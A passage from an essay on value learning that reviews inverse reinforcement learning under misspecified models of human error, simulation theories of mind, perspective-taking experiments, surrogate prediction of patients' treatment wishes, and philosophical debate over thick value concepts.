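Their system calculates the probability of many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, given the walks. In one test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The system gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could account for the trip to the café only as a random slip.

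Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their system, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, which gives better evidence, they told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. These people rated temptation, whether she gave in to it or avoided it, as the best explanation of what she did next. People who knew nothing about her earlier trips or her knowledge of the area often gave other explanations, such as that she had not known about the nearer shop.

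This method can find only the weaknesses that someone has written down. It also assumes that the walker's real preference is the one she has from a distance, though one could argue that she found out what she wanted when she reached the doughnut shop. Her route is the same either way, so it can't show which interpretation is right. Evans and colleagues checked their system against human judgement, so what counted as a correct answer also depended on people's assumptions. They call finding another standard a priority for later work.

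A system that ignores a person's biases can misjudge what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various kinds of irrationality and compared a system that was given the correct model of each kind with one that always assumed noisy but unbiased choice. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did, and some biases made the agent's wants easier to infer when the system had the correct model. One simulated agent could see only a few steps ahead, so it walked to a small reward nearby and missed a larger one further off. A system that assumed noisy choice would infer that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

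### How wrong the model can be

Nobody will write a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether an almost correct model leads to almost correct conclusions about what a person wants. The output alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong model still yields a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own.

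Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. The noisy-choice model correctly identifies the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if their slips don't follow the assumed pattern. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up every day fails this condition. To rank all policies correctly, the model also needs the right pattern of slips, but it can be wrong about β, which measures how reliably someone picks what they want, as long as β is positive.

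Errors about how people discount the future are more dangerous. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee of exactly the right ranking, but they presumed that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred rewards almost unrelated to the true ones.

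The cause is the ambiguity over whether the student enjoys lectures or only wants the degree. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 treats r(s, a) and r(s, a) + 0.99h(s′) − h(s) as the same wants for any function h, and may settle on either. If the person's true factor is 0.98, these are different wants, and they differ in effect by 0.01 × h(s′) whenever the person enters situation s′. If h is 10,000 there, the difference is 100, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. The same problem arises if the system is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

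The theorem describes what could happen, but a system that avoids extravagant reward functions might never choose such an h. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates may help, as long as the true reward function is still among them. Deciding which candidates to keep requires a further assumption about what people want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a bad case. When actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal, one can invent a person who differs from the model as little as one likes but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. However, this person would have to behave oddly at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record. To exclude such people, Hong and colleagues assume, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never moves anyone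 from chocolate to vanilla. They then prove that

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c is a constant that is larger the more strongly the assumption holds. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. In simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, which included data from human players, small errors in the model did lead to small errors in the rewards.

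Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between two lists of numbers. If tea is worth 0.01 to the woman and coffee −0.01, the reversed rewards are very close by this measure, but a helper using them would always serve the wrong drink. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, although there are usually many. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem in which the chocolate assumption fails. The two sets of results are compatible, since better models of people probably give better estimates in ordinary cases, but there is no general guarantee that a small error is harmless.

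Newer work supports this mixed picture. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who act as if their rewards were slightly different from the true ones. Their loss grows with the square of the difference, so halving the difference quarters the loss. This result applies to someone who slightly overrates tea, but not to someone whose habits directly oppose what they want. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated an agent learning which of four options was best and an observer who misjudged the agent's initial uncertainty. The observer's errors were largest early and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, so more data can correct some mistakes about the person.

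A system can also be wrong about the person's options. Suppose the woman drinks instant coffee because the espresso machine is broken. A system that doesn't know this will conclude that she likes instant better. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that in the most extreme case a robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and learns the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors about the options do much less harm, so Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest that designers who are unsure should lean towards the less harmful errors.

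Designers can also make a system account for what it doesn't know. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. The woman's record showed that β times her preference for tea is about 1. If β lies between 1 and 2, her preference lies between 0.5 and 1, and the safest estimate is 0.75, which is wrong by at most 0.25. If β might also be −1, her preference might be −1. The safest estimate is then 0, which could be wrong by 1 and doesn't fit the record. Assuming that β is positive therefore reduces the worst-case error from 1 to 0.25.

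### Learning from examples with known answers

Researchers can collect cases in which they know both what a person did and what the person wanted, rather than describe how people go wrong. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on such pairs to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The only demonstrations were gestures, in which an arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Robots trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

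In another test, the demonstrator reached towards the wrong place according to a fixed rule, which in the extreme case gave the mirror image of the goal. Nobody can detect such a reversal from behaviour alone, but the system still learned what the demonstrator was after, because the labelled examples showed how the demonstrator's movements related to its goals.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, their method does as well on average as the behaviour allows. One condition is that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so a system trained on people who point at what they want will misread someone who points at what they fear. The method can also need a lot of data. In a version of the carrying task with misleading demonstrations, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers cut the training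 set from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each to 80 tasks with 100 each. When the labels didn't cover some situations, the system sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could earn without doing the task.

For human values, the main difficulty is getting the labels. In a simulation, the programmer sets the rewards and so knows them. With human volunteers, an experimenter can assign a goal, such as landing a spacecraft, and assume that they adopt it. But no experimenter can assign a woman the wish to forgive her brother. Someone would have to look at real cases of forgiveness and judge what the people wanted, and the labels would depend on that person's assumptions about wants and mistakes.

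### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues for extracting those assumptions from people because a machine that learned how people interpret one another could work out anyone's values, not just those of one woman it had studied. He adds that these methods of interpretation partly define human values, which do not exist in the world ready to be found.

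The critic's reply that the methods are as hard to identify as the preferences is a strong one. The sister's remark that the woman was hurt rather than angry is another piece of behaviour. The sister would make the same remarks whether she was reporting what she thinks or reading people perfectly and always reporting the opposite. Her method might also be mistaken. If she thinks the woman wants to be left alone, but would realise after more thought that the woman wants company, a machine that copies the sister's first judgement will copy the error.

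Armstrong granted the point but thought that an observer could still succeed by examining an agent's internal workings. The theorem is about observers who see only behaviour, and two agents can behave identically while working differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs for Alice, a poker player who wants either Bob's money or Bob himself. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell in which one Alice wants the money.

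Someone who reads a program's code still assumes that the program wants whatever it steers towards. That assumption can be stated briefly, however large the program is. The reader also has to know that the quantity labelled as a chance of winning really represents one. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and it is much harder with a brain, which has no labels.

For human beings, Armstrong suggested looking for the mental models in which people picture a situation and mark some outcomes as better than others. The critic asked how anyone would know which marks belong to the person. When the woman imagines what her brother wants, her brain contains a model of him with his preferences marked in it. Anyone scanning her brain for her values would have to exclude those preferences, and would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong answered that reflexes don't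 but people's attitudes to their own reflexes do, which is a reasonable judgment, but not one he could have gotten from a scan. He also admitted that neuroscience was far from doing any of this. Even so, the critic said that, of the approaches to value learning, this one seemed the most promising.

### Taking people's word for it

Asking the woman whether she prefers tea would not by itself show what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. Her imaginary opposite, who wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her own wants, would give the same answer. A system that believes what people say about their wants is therefore making a normative assumption.

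The system needs only a weak assumption about how often people tell the truth about what they prefer. Suppose a woman chooses tea, and the system thinks it equally likely that she prefers tea and that she prefers coffee but chooses against her preference. Let q be the probability that she tells the truth about such things. If she then says she prefers tea, the odds that she does are q to 1 − q, or nine to one if q is 0.9. This calculation requires no theory of her biases, and the system can use the same rule for questions about loans, brothers and religion. What she says can also reveal which of her actions are mistakes. If a smoker says she wishes she could stop, the system has reason not to treat every cigarette as evidence of what she wants.

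Her statements can't establish q, however, because her opposite would make the same ones.

There are also good reasons to set q lower for some topics than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a puzzle of rational choice and then argued for one of the answers. Some people changed their minds, contradicting what they had just said was rational. Other research finds that people are partly blind to their own biases. The woman is probably reliable about tea, but less so about whether she bears a grudge. Armstrong regards asking people as one method among several, and thinks a definition of preferences would help a system determine when to stop relying on their answers, for example when they have a reason to lie.

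Any system that can follow what people say could adopt the rule of believing them unless there is reason for doubt. Someone has to decide that this is a good rule, but applying it doesn't require a human body or upbringing. So testimony is a serious problem for the claim that an outsider can't acquire the necessary assumptions.

### Inferring one value from another

Even a system that interpreted every action and statement correctly would have evidence about only a few of a person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a value most people have never had occasion to show. Music services can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band by comparing them with millions of other listeners, but this doesn't work for a highly personal situation or a catastrophe that has never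 happened.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to assume that people value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning system may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would miss the fact that she wants to avoid the flu, and so would have no idea what she thinks of hand-washing. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is

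V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and the sum covers every further outcome x that it might affect. The impact on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the same expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Without it her expected value is −10, and with it −4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. If she believed that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

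The system needs to know some of the person's values and her beliefs about what causes what. It can then estimate her attitude to things that neither of them has encountered. The calculation doesn't require a human point of view. But her beliefs are hard to learn because, as Bellot and colleagues show, behaviour often fits several accounts of an agent's causal beliefs. Beliefs can also be false, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should hand a cigarette to someone who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

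The formula also doesn't specify where r(o) comes from. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, and the argument is convincing for scorpions and vaccines, which people care about mainly because of their effects. It is less convincing for the woman who ended a friendship over a small lie. She may have feared bigger lies later, in which case the formula applies. But if she minded the lie itself, the system has to learn that as a basic value, and there may be a great many such values.

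Even the easy cases depend on knowing some basic values. De Font-Reaulx is sure that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, a stranger to him, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health and bodily integrity. This assumes that the cousin values these things, as people in general do. Most people would assume so without any data, by considering how they would feel about the scorpion themselves.

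## Using one's own mind as a model of others

People can judge how a stranger feels about a scorpion by how they would feel about it themselves. Philosophers call this simulation, which means understanding another mind by using one's own to work out how one would respond in the other's situation. If people depend on simulation to learn what others value, a machine without a human mind has to learn this some other way, and might learn it less well.

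### How simulation works

The modern version of the idea dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper on it. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, describes one of Gordon's examples. Someone imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks, "what shall I do now?" The footsteps are pretended, but the person really believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder, and finds the thought of an intruder awful. They use their ordinary way of making decisions to reach an answer, perhaps to call the police. They don't act on it, because the process is running "off-line".

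Predicting someone else's reaction takes more pretence than predicting one's own. Suppose a woman lent her brother money, and her sister wonders whether she will forgive him. The sister imagines having made the loan, sets aside her own irritation with him, and adopts the woman's belief that he was desperate. She notices that she feels inclined to let the matter drop, and attributes that inclination to the woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), the philosopher Alvin Goldman divides this process into three stages. The simulator produces a pretend mental state, recognises what kind of state it is, and ascribes it to the other person. Gordon thinks the middle stage is unnecessary, because someone who imagines being the woman can simply consider the loan from her side.

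The main rival account, known as the theory theory, holds that people predict one another by applying general knowledge about minds, mostly without being aware of it. One principle might be that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Some theorists think children work out such principles from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think many are innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or can build a model and see how it flies. A person who simulates uses their own mind as the model and doesn't need to know the laws that govern it.

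Some evidence for simulation comes from Huntington's disease, which damages the brain. People with the disease may have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it on other people's faces, even though they can see the faces and know what disgust is. They can still recognise disgust from other visual cues. Feeling an emotion therefore seems to be one way people detect it in others, but not the only way.

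Many researchers now believe that people use both simulation and theory. Heal suggests that simulation covers reasoning and theory covers the rest. If someone wants sushi and knows a restaurant that takes orders by phone, we can predict that they will call by imagining that we want and know the same things. If someone has taken an unfamiliar drug, we need information about the drug, because its effect on the mind doesn't come from reasoning.

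### Minds that are not alike

Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a disguised form of theorizing. People who pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can imagine what would happen only by using their knowledge of physics, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person resembles other people but not a bridge. Davies reports that Goldman thought a simulation can succeed without a theory, provided that the same kind of process drives both minds and both start from similar states.

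Frank Jackson answered that a simulator must believe that people are psychologically alike, which is itself a small theory. But simulation may work as long as people are alike, even if the simulator doesn't believe they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to salt, which dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without any knowledge of chemistry being involved.

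The likeness between people also helps an observer separate someone's wants from their planner, the part of the mind that turns wants into actions. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. The sister in effect assumes that the woman's planner works like her own, so if a doughnut shop on the way to a café would tempt her, she expects it to tempt the woman too. She doesn't need an explicit theory of temptation, but she is still making a normative assumption, and she would misread anyone whose planner worked very differently.

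Heal and Goldman's reply to Dennett also implies that an outsider can predict something without resembling it. An engineer has no inner resemblance to a bridge, yet by using a theory of how bridges behave, predicts its movements far better than someone who imagines being one. A machine very unlike a person would likewise need a theory of people, and the case for simulation does not show how good that theory could become.

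### Seeing a consideration as a reason

Some philosophers argue that even a theory that predicted everything the woman did would miss her reasons. R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher of history, thought that understanding people as rational agents requires rethinking their thoughts oneself, which he called re-enactment. Heal and Karsten Stueber have developed the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* sets out Stueber's version.

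Suppose the brother gambled the loan away and then confessed, and the woman forgave him. The confession may simply have caused her to forgive him, as a good night's sleep might have. To recognise it as her reason, we have to see that it counted in favour of forgiving him, given what else she believed and wanted. It would count for less if a creditor had been about to tell her anyway, and for more if the brother had never admitted a fault before. No one could list in advance everything that might matter. AI researchers call this the frame problem, and no one has found a general rule for picking out the relevant beliefs. People still manage to pick them out by putting themselves in the situation and thinking about what to do. Stueber concludes that we rely on this practical ability to recognise someone's beliefs and desires as reasons.

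Carl Hempel, who held that explanations in history have the same form as those in science, gave empathy a smaller role. He thought it might suggest a hypothesis to the sister. But the fact that she would have forgiven him does not establish that people like the woman generally forgive in such circumstances, and Hempel thought an explanation needs a regularity of that kind. William Dray, a follower of Collingwood, answered that we explain an action by showing that it was the appropriate thing to do. Hempel replied that this shows at most why the woman should have forgiven her brother, not why she did. Stueber accepts the point and agrees that explanations by reasons rely on generalisations, but holds that generalisations alone can't establish that a particular belief was a reason.

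Defenders of theory can also question what follows from the frame problem. If no one can state a rule for relevance, the skill of judging it is hard to put into words, but a nonhuman system might still learn it. Such a system could learn from many examples that a forced confession counts for less than a free one, and apply this to new cases. Stueber might reply that any system that can do this in unfamiliar situations is thinking the matter through, and so is re-enacting the woman's thoughts. The argument would then stand, but a machine could pass the test. Alternatively, Stueber might insist that knowing what people give weight to is different from finding that it has weight. The argument would then be about the participant's perspective, and successful prediction would not refute it.

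Humans can't always re-enact one another's thoughts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters. Most people who read a shooter's manifesto still can't see how its motives could be reasons for murder, so they explain the killings using generalisations about isolation and depression. They are then relying on theory, as an artificial outsider would.

### The stubbed toe

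Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, apply the idea of simulation to machines in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that people often wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to tell friends from future traitors, but found other brains too complicated to predict. In their account, because our ancestors' brains resembled one another, evolution gave them a special mode for pretending to be someone else, which reused the machinery of their own thoughts. This mode is not completely separate from a person's own feelings, so some of the imagined pain gets through and makes the observer wince.

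An AI system can't begin by using its own mind as a model of people. Gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system to reduce its errors, has no humanlike brain to reuse at the start. The system can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes or pain signals. It also can't predict what people will find funny by asking what it would find funny. It has to learn from scratch to model something unlike itself.

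Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a machine acquires its model of people by a different route fits Heal and Goldman's reply to Dennett, but it doesn't imply that the finished model will be poor. That would need separate evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that an AI can't initially use its own mind as a shortcut to understanding people, and add in a note that minds can come to model other minds in many ways. For example, a system trained on human writing can learn that stubbed toes hurt, because people have written a great deal about pain. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they end up simulating the people they describe.

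The second claim is that human sympathy grew out of the shortcut, so a machine that learned about people in another way would not acquire sympathy along with the knowledge. But even in humans, sharing a feeling is only loosely connected to caring about the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can recognise another's need and feel concern without feeling anything similar. People who do share the feeling may be so overwhelmed that they think only of their own distress. The brain's response to another person's pain also varies with how close the observer feels to that person and whether the pain seems justified. A machine's failure to wince is therefore weak evidence that it lacks sympathy. Still, the evolutionary story, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call oversimplified, gives some reason to expect that a machine could know a great deal about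 pain without being moved by it.

### Imagining and asking

Even humans are not very good at using their own sense of humour to predict what others will find funny. In *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), pairs of strangers got acquainted and then guessed how the other would rate twelve sexist jokes, some aimed at men and some at women. The correlation between the guesses and the real ratings averaged only 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among participants told to imagine themselves in the other person's position, it was 0.07, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

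This was one of 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, most of which tested whether deliberately taking another person's perspective makes judgements more accurate. When the researchers described eight of the tests to 336 people, about 68% predicted that perspective takers would do better than a control group.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos, saying what emotion a face or posture expressed, whether a smile was genuine, or whether a speaker was lying. Participants told to imagine being the other person took longer than the control group and reported trying harder to adopt that person's perspective. Overall, they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but most of the individual experiments found no significant difference, and in one test of fake smiles they were more accurate.

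In the next nine experiments, including the one with jokes, the participants had at least met each other, and some were married. They predicted each other's opinions and tastes, among other things. Perspective taking did not improve accuracy here either, and on one of three measures it made accuracy slightly worse.

Perspective taking did reduce one kind of error. In a story used in four of the experiments, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. Vicki has no reason to look in the red container, but control groups' average estimates of the chance that she would look there first ranged from 21% to 39%, compared with 17% to 30% among perspective takers. Simulation theorists expect such errors because setting aside one's own knowledge takes effort.

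Relying less on one's own point of view helps only if the other person's is different. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married couples predicted each other's preferences. The spouses would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their partners agreed with them about everything.

The final experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all of the statements or half of them. These couples discussed the statements in words, so the predictor still had to work out which number the partner would choose.

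| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Someone choosing numbers at random would get about three right. The gap between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the perspective takers' average error was significantly larger, at 1.71 points compared with 1.46. Predictors in every group greatly overestimated their accuracy, and those who had asked were not significantly more confident than those who had only imagined.

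Simulation may still be useful, since people in the control groups were free to simulate and many probably did. The experiments show only that telling people to simulate, or to simulate more, doesn't help. This may be because, under Goldman's conditions, a simulation gives the right result only if it starts from the right beliefs and desires, and imagining harder supplies no new facts about either. Asking the other person does supply such facts, and a machine can ask too. But asking improved predictions only for the statements that the couple had discussed.

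### What patients would have chosen

If a patient can't make decisions and hasn't appointed anyone to make them, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no single medically best treatment. The right choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits, so the surrogate has to know something about the patient's values.

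*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises their 2006 review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imaginary scenarios. In one scenario, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, with little hope of recovery, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and in several studies doctors were less accurate than either.

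Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help, and *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites later research with similar results. In the experiment where asking helped couples so much, the couples had just discussed the exact statements on the test, which may explain the different result. A daughter who has talked in general terms with her father about the end of life may still not know what he would want in this particular coma.

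Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment only if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, a preference that surveys suggested most Americans share. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' choices, and the surrogates 78.4%. The surrogates probably scored above their usual 68% because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers adapted the rule to wording such as "unlikely".

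The rule and the surrogates may have made different mistakes. Suppose 75 out of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a permanent coma, about the proportion found in one national survey. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about those 75 and wrong about the other 25. Surrogates could also be right about 75 patients by correctly identifying 15 of the 25 who want treatment and 60 of the 75 who don't. A patient with unusual wishes would be better off with such a surrogate than with the rule.

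More detailed predictors could take account of such differences. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then using the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version based on machine learning, which Georg Starke and colleagues built using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Code & Cure, a podcast on AI in medicine, presented the study as a sign that machine learning might predict someone's wishes about resuscitation better than their partner could. The study was a proof of concept in one country, so it is weaker evidence than the many studies of surrogates.

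Patients change their minds, so no one can predict their later wishes perfectly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. These changes don't excuse the surrogates' errors, though, because the surrogates were predicting answers that patients had already given. The same paper says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if they were right 68% of the time overall and guessing would be right half the time. The survey-based rule is a more demanding comparison, and surrogates only matched it.

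Relatives share the patient's human nature and often much of the patient's life, yet their predictions are wrong about a third of the time. A shared nature is therefore not enough for accurate prediction. It also isn't necessary for matching relatives' accuracy on this task, because a rule with no mind did equally well.

This result doesn't refute Stueber's argument, because the argument concerns the recognition of reasons, and the studies scored only whether the surrogate gave the patient's answer. The rule also depends on human thought in a way its score doesn't reflect, since it summarises what people said after considering for themselves whether life in a coma would be worth living. A father who would otherwise refuse a breathing machine might want to stay on one for three more months because his first grandchild is due by then. The rule would get his choice wrong. A system with more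 data might get it right by learning that patients expecting a grandchild accept treatment more often. His daughter could see why the birth mattered to him even if no other patient had ever given that reason.

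## Applying value concepts to new cases

Someone who knows what cruelty is can usually recognise a new form of it, much as a daughter needs no record of similar patients to see why her father would want to live until his first grandchild is born. Several philosophers have argued that applying a value concept to new cases depends on sharing the outlook of the people who use it, or at least on being able to imagine that outlook. If these philosophers are right, an observer who had only a record of what people have called cruel could not work out what else they would call cruel.

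The debate centres on thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) compares calling someone bad with calling her wicked. "Bad" is a thin concept because it expresses disapproval but gives little idea of what she is like. "Wicked" also expresses disapproval but gives a better idea of how she treats people. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1985, held that thick concepts guide action and that whether they apply depends on the facts. Whether a soldier is brave, for example, depends on what the soldier did.

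Finding out which facts a thick concept depends on may be harder for an outsider than it looks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude. Even if this description is sufficient, there may be other ways of being rude, and an outsider who knew only Foot's description would miss them.

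### McDowell's argument

John McDowell's 1981 paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* was a response to two other philosophers, R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. As Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, McDowell took both of them to divide a value judgement into two parts. Someone who calls an act cruel detects a feature that anyone could detect, whatever their values, and responds to it with disapproval. On this view an outsider could learn to detect the same feature, and would lack only the disapproval. McDowell's argument against it has five steps:

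1. Whether an act is cruel depends on its other features. Two acts that were alike in every non-evaluative respect, including what everyone felt and intended, could not differ in cruelty.
2. It doesn't follow that all cruel acts resemble one another in some way that a person could notice without evaluating them. They may have nothing in common except that they are cruel.
3. To apply a concept to new cases, a person has to grasp what its instances have in common.
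4. So an observer who lacks the evaluative outlook might know every past case, described in neutral terms, and still not know how to go on.
5. If so, mastering the concept can't consist in detecting a neutral feature and adding an attitude.

Philosophers call the idea in the second step shapelessness. Suppose the brother who borrowed money from the woman teases her by imitating how she checks the front door three times before going out. At home she laughs and imitates him back, and anyone would call the teasing affectionate. The same imitation in front of her new employer would be cruel.

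An outsider who compares the two occasions might conclude that teasing is cruel in public. The outsider can add an exception for each case that doesn't fit, but the next case may need another. The brother also does the imitation in a speech at her birthday party, in front of sixty people, and she is delighted. Neither her laughter nor her hurt reliably shows whether the teasing is cruel. She laughed in front of her employer to hide her embarrassment, and the imitation once hurt her because she had just heard about a burglary at a friend's house, which was bad luck, since her brother couldn't have known. People who understand cruelty would explain the difference by saying that he humiliated her in front of someone whose respect she needed, but "humiliated" is another value concept.

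Margaret Little gives a wider range of examples, which Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party may all be cruel, but the pain of a spinal tap, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back, is not. Little thinks only the concept of cruelty can express what the cruel acts have in common.

McDowell's second step is only that cruel acts *may* have nothing in common besides being cruel. Väyrynen found no direct argument in the literature that they don't. The strongest conclusion he found anyone explicitly defending was that, for all we know, value concepts are shapeless in this way.

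He also distinguishes the claim that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include any neutral pattern from the claim that no such pattern exists, even one that a long investigation might uncover. The meaning of "water" doesn't include H₂O, but chemists found that water is H₂O. A machine that learns from many examples is more like the chemists than like someone reflecting on the meaning of a word. McDowell's supporters would need the second claim to show that such a machine must fail, and that claim is much harder to establish.

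### Imagining an outlook without adopting it

Many anthropologists learn to use words such as "chaste" correctly among people whose sexual morality they reject. Williams accepted McDowell's argument but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required only that the anthropologist "grasp imaginatively" the word's evaluative point. She imagines accepting the community's view of sex long enough to anticipate what its members will say. She might then predict that they will call a married woman unchaste for joking with a travelling salesman, even if no earlier case involved a joke.

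Williams's observer has to be able to imagine having a community's values but doesn't have to share them, which is a much weaker demand on outsiders. Similarly, people can simulate a decision without acting on it. By this standard, a machine would not need to disapprove of cruelty to recognise it.

But the anthropologist has values of her own. Even if she doesn't value chastity, she knows what it is to find something shameful or disloyal, and can adapt those ideas. Her success shows that an observer doesn't need to share the community's particular values, but it leaves open whether an observer needs to have any values at all. A machine might be like someone who could not accept the point of moral goodness even in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers such a person and says they would be very strange but do not seem impossible.

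### Whether there is a pattern to find

How far an outsider can get also depends on how the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept fit together. Roberts distinguishes three accounts on which the two parts are separable. The simplest, which resembles Hare's, can be written as

x is cruel if and only if x is C, and x is bad because it is C,

where C is a neutral description. Hare thought that someone who judges one act bad for being C must, to be consistent, judge every other act that is C bad as well. C alone would then settle which acts are cruel, and an outsider could learn to spot C. McDowell's argument is effective against this account, provided that nobody can pick out the cruel acts without evaluating.

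A second account keeps the formula but makes the badness depend on context in a way that no finite set of principles can capture. Simon Blackburn gives the example of people who use "fat" with a sneer. They may exempt the singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much in other ways. Nobody could list in advance every reason they might make an exception, so an outsider would never find a complete rule for their use of the word.

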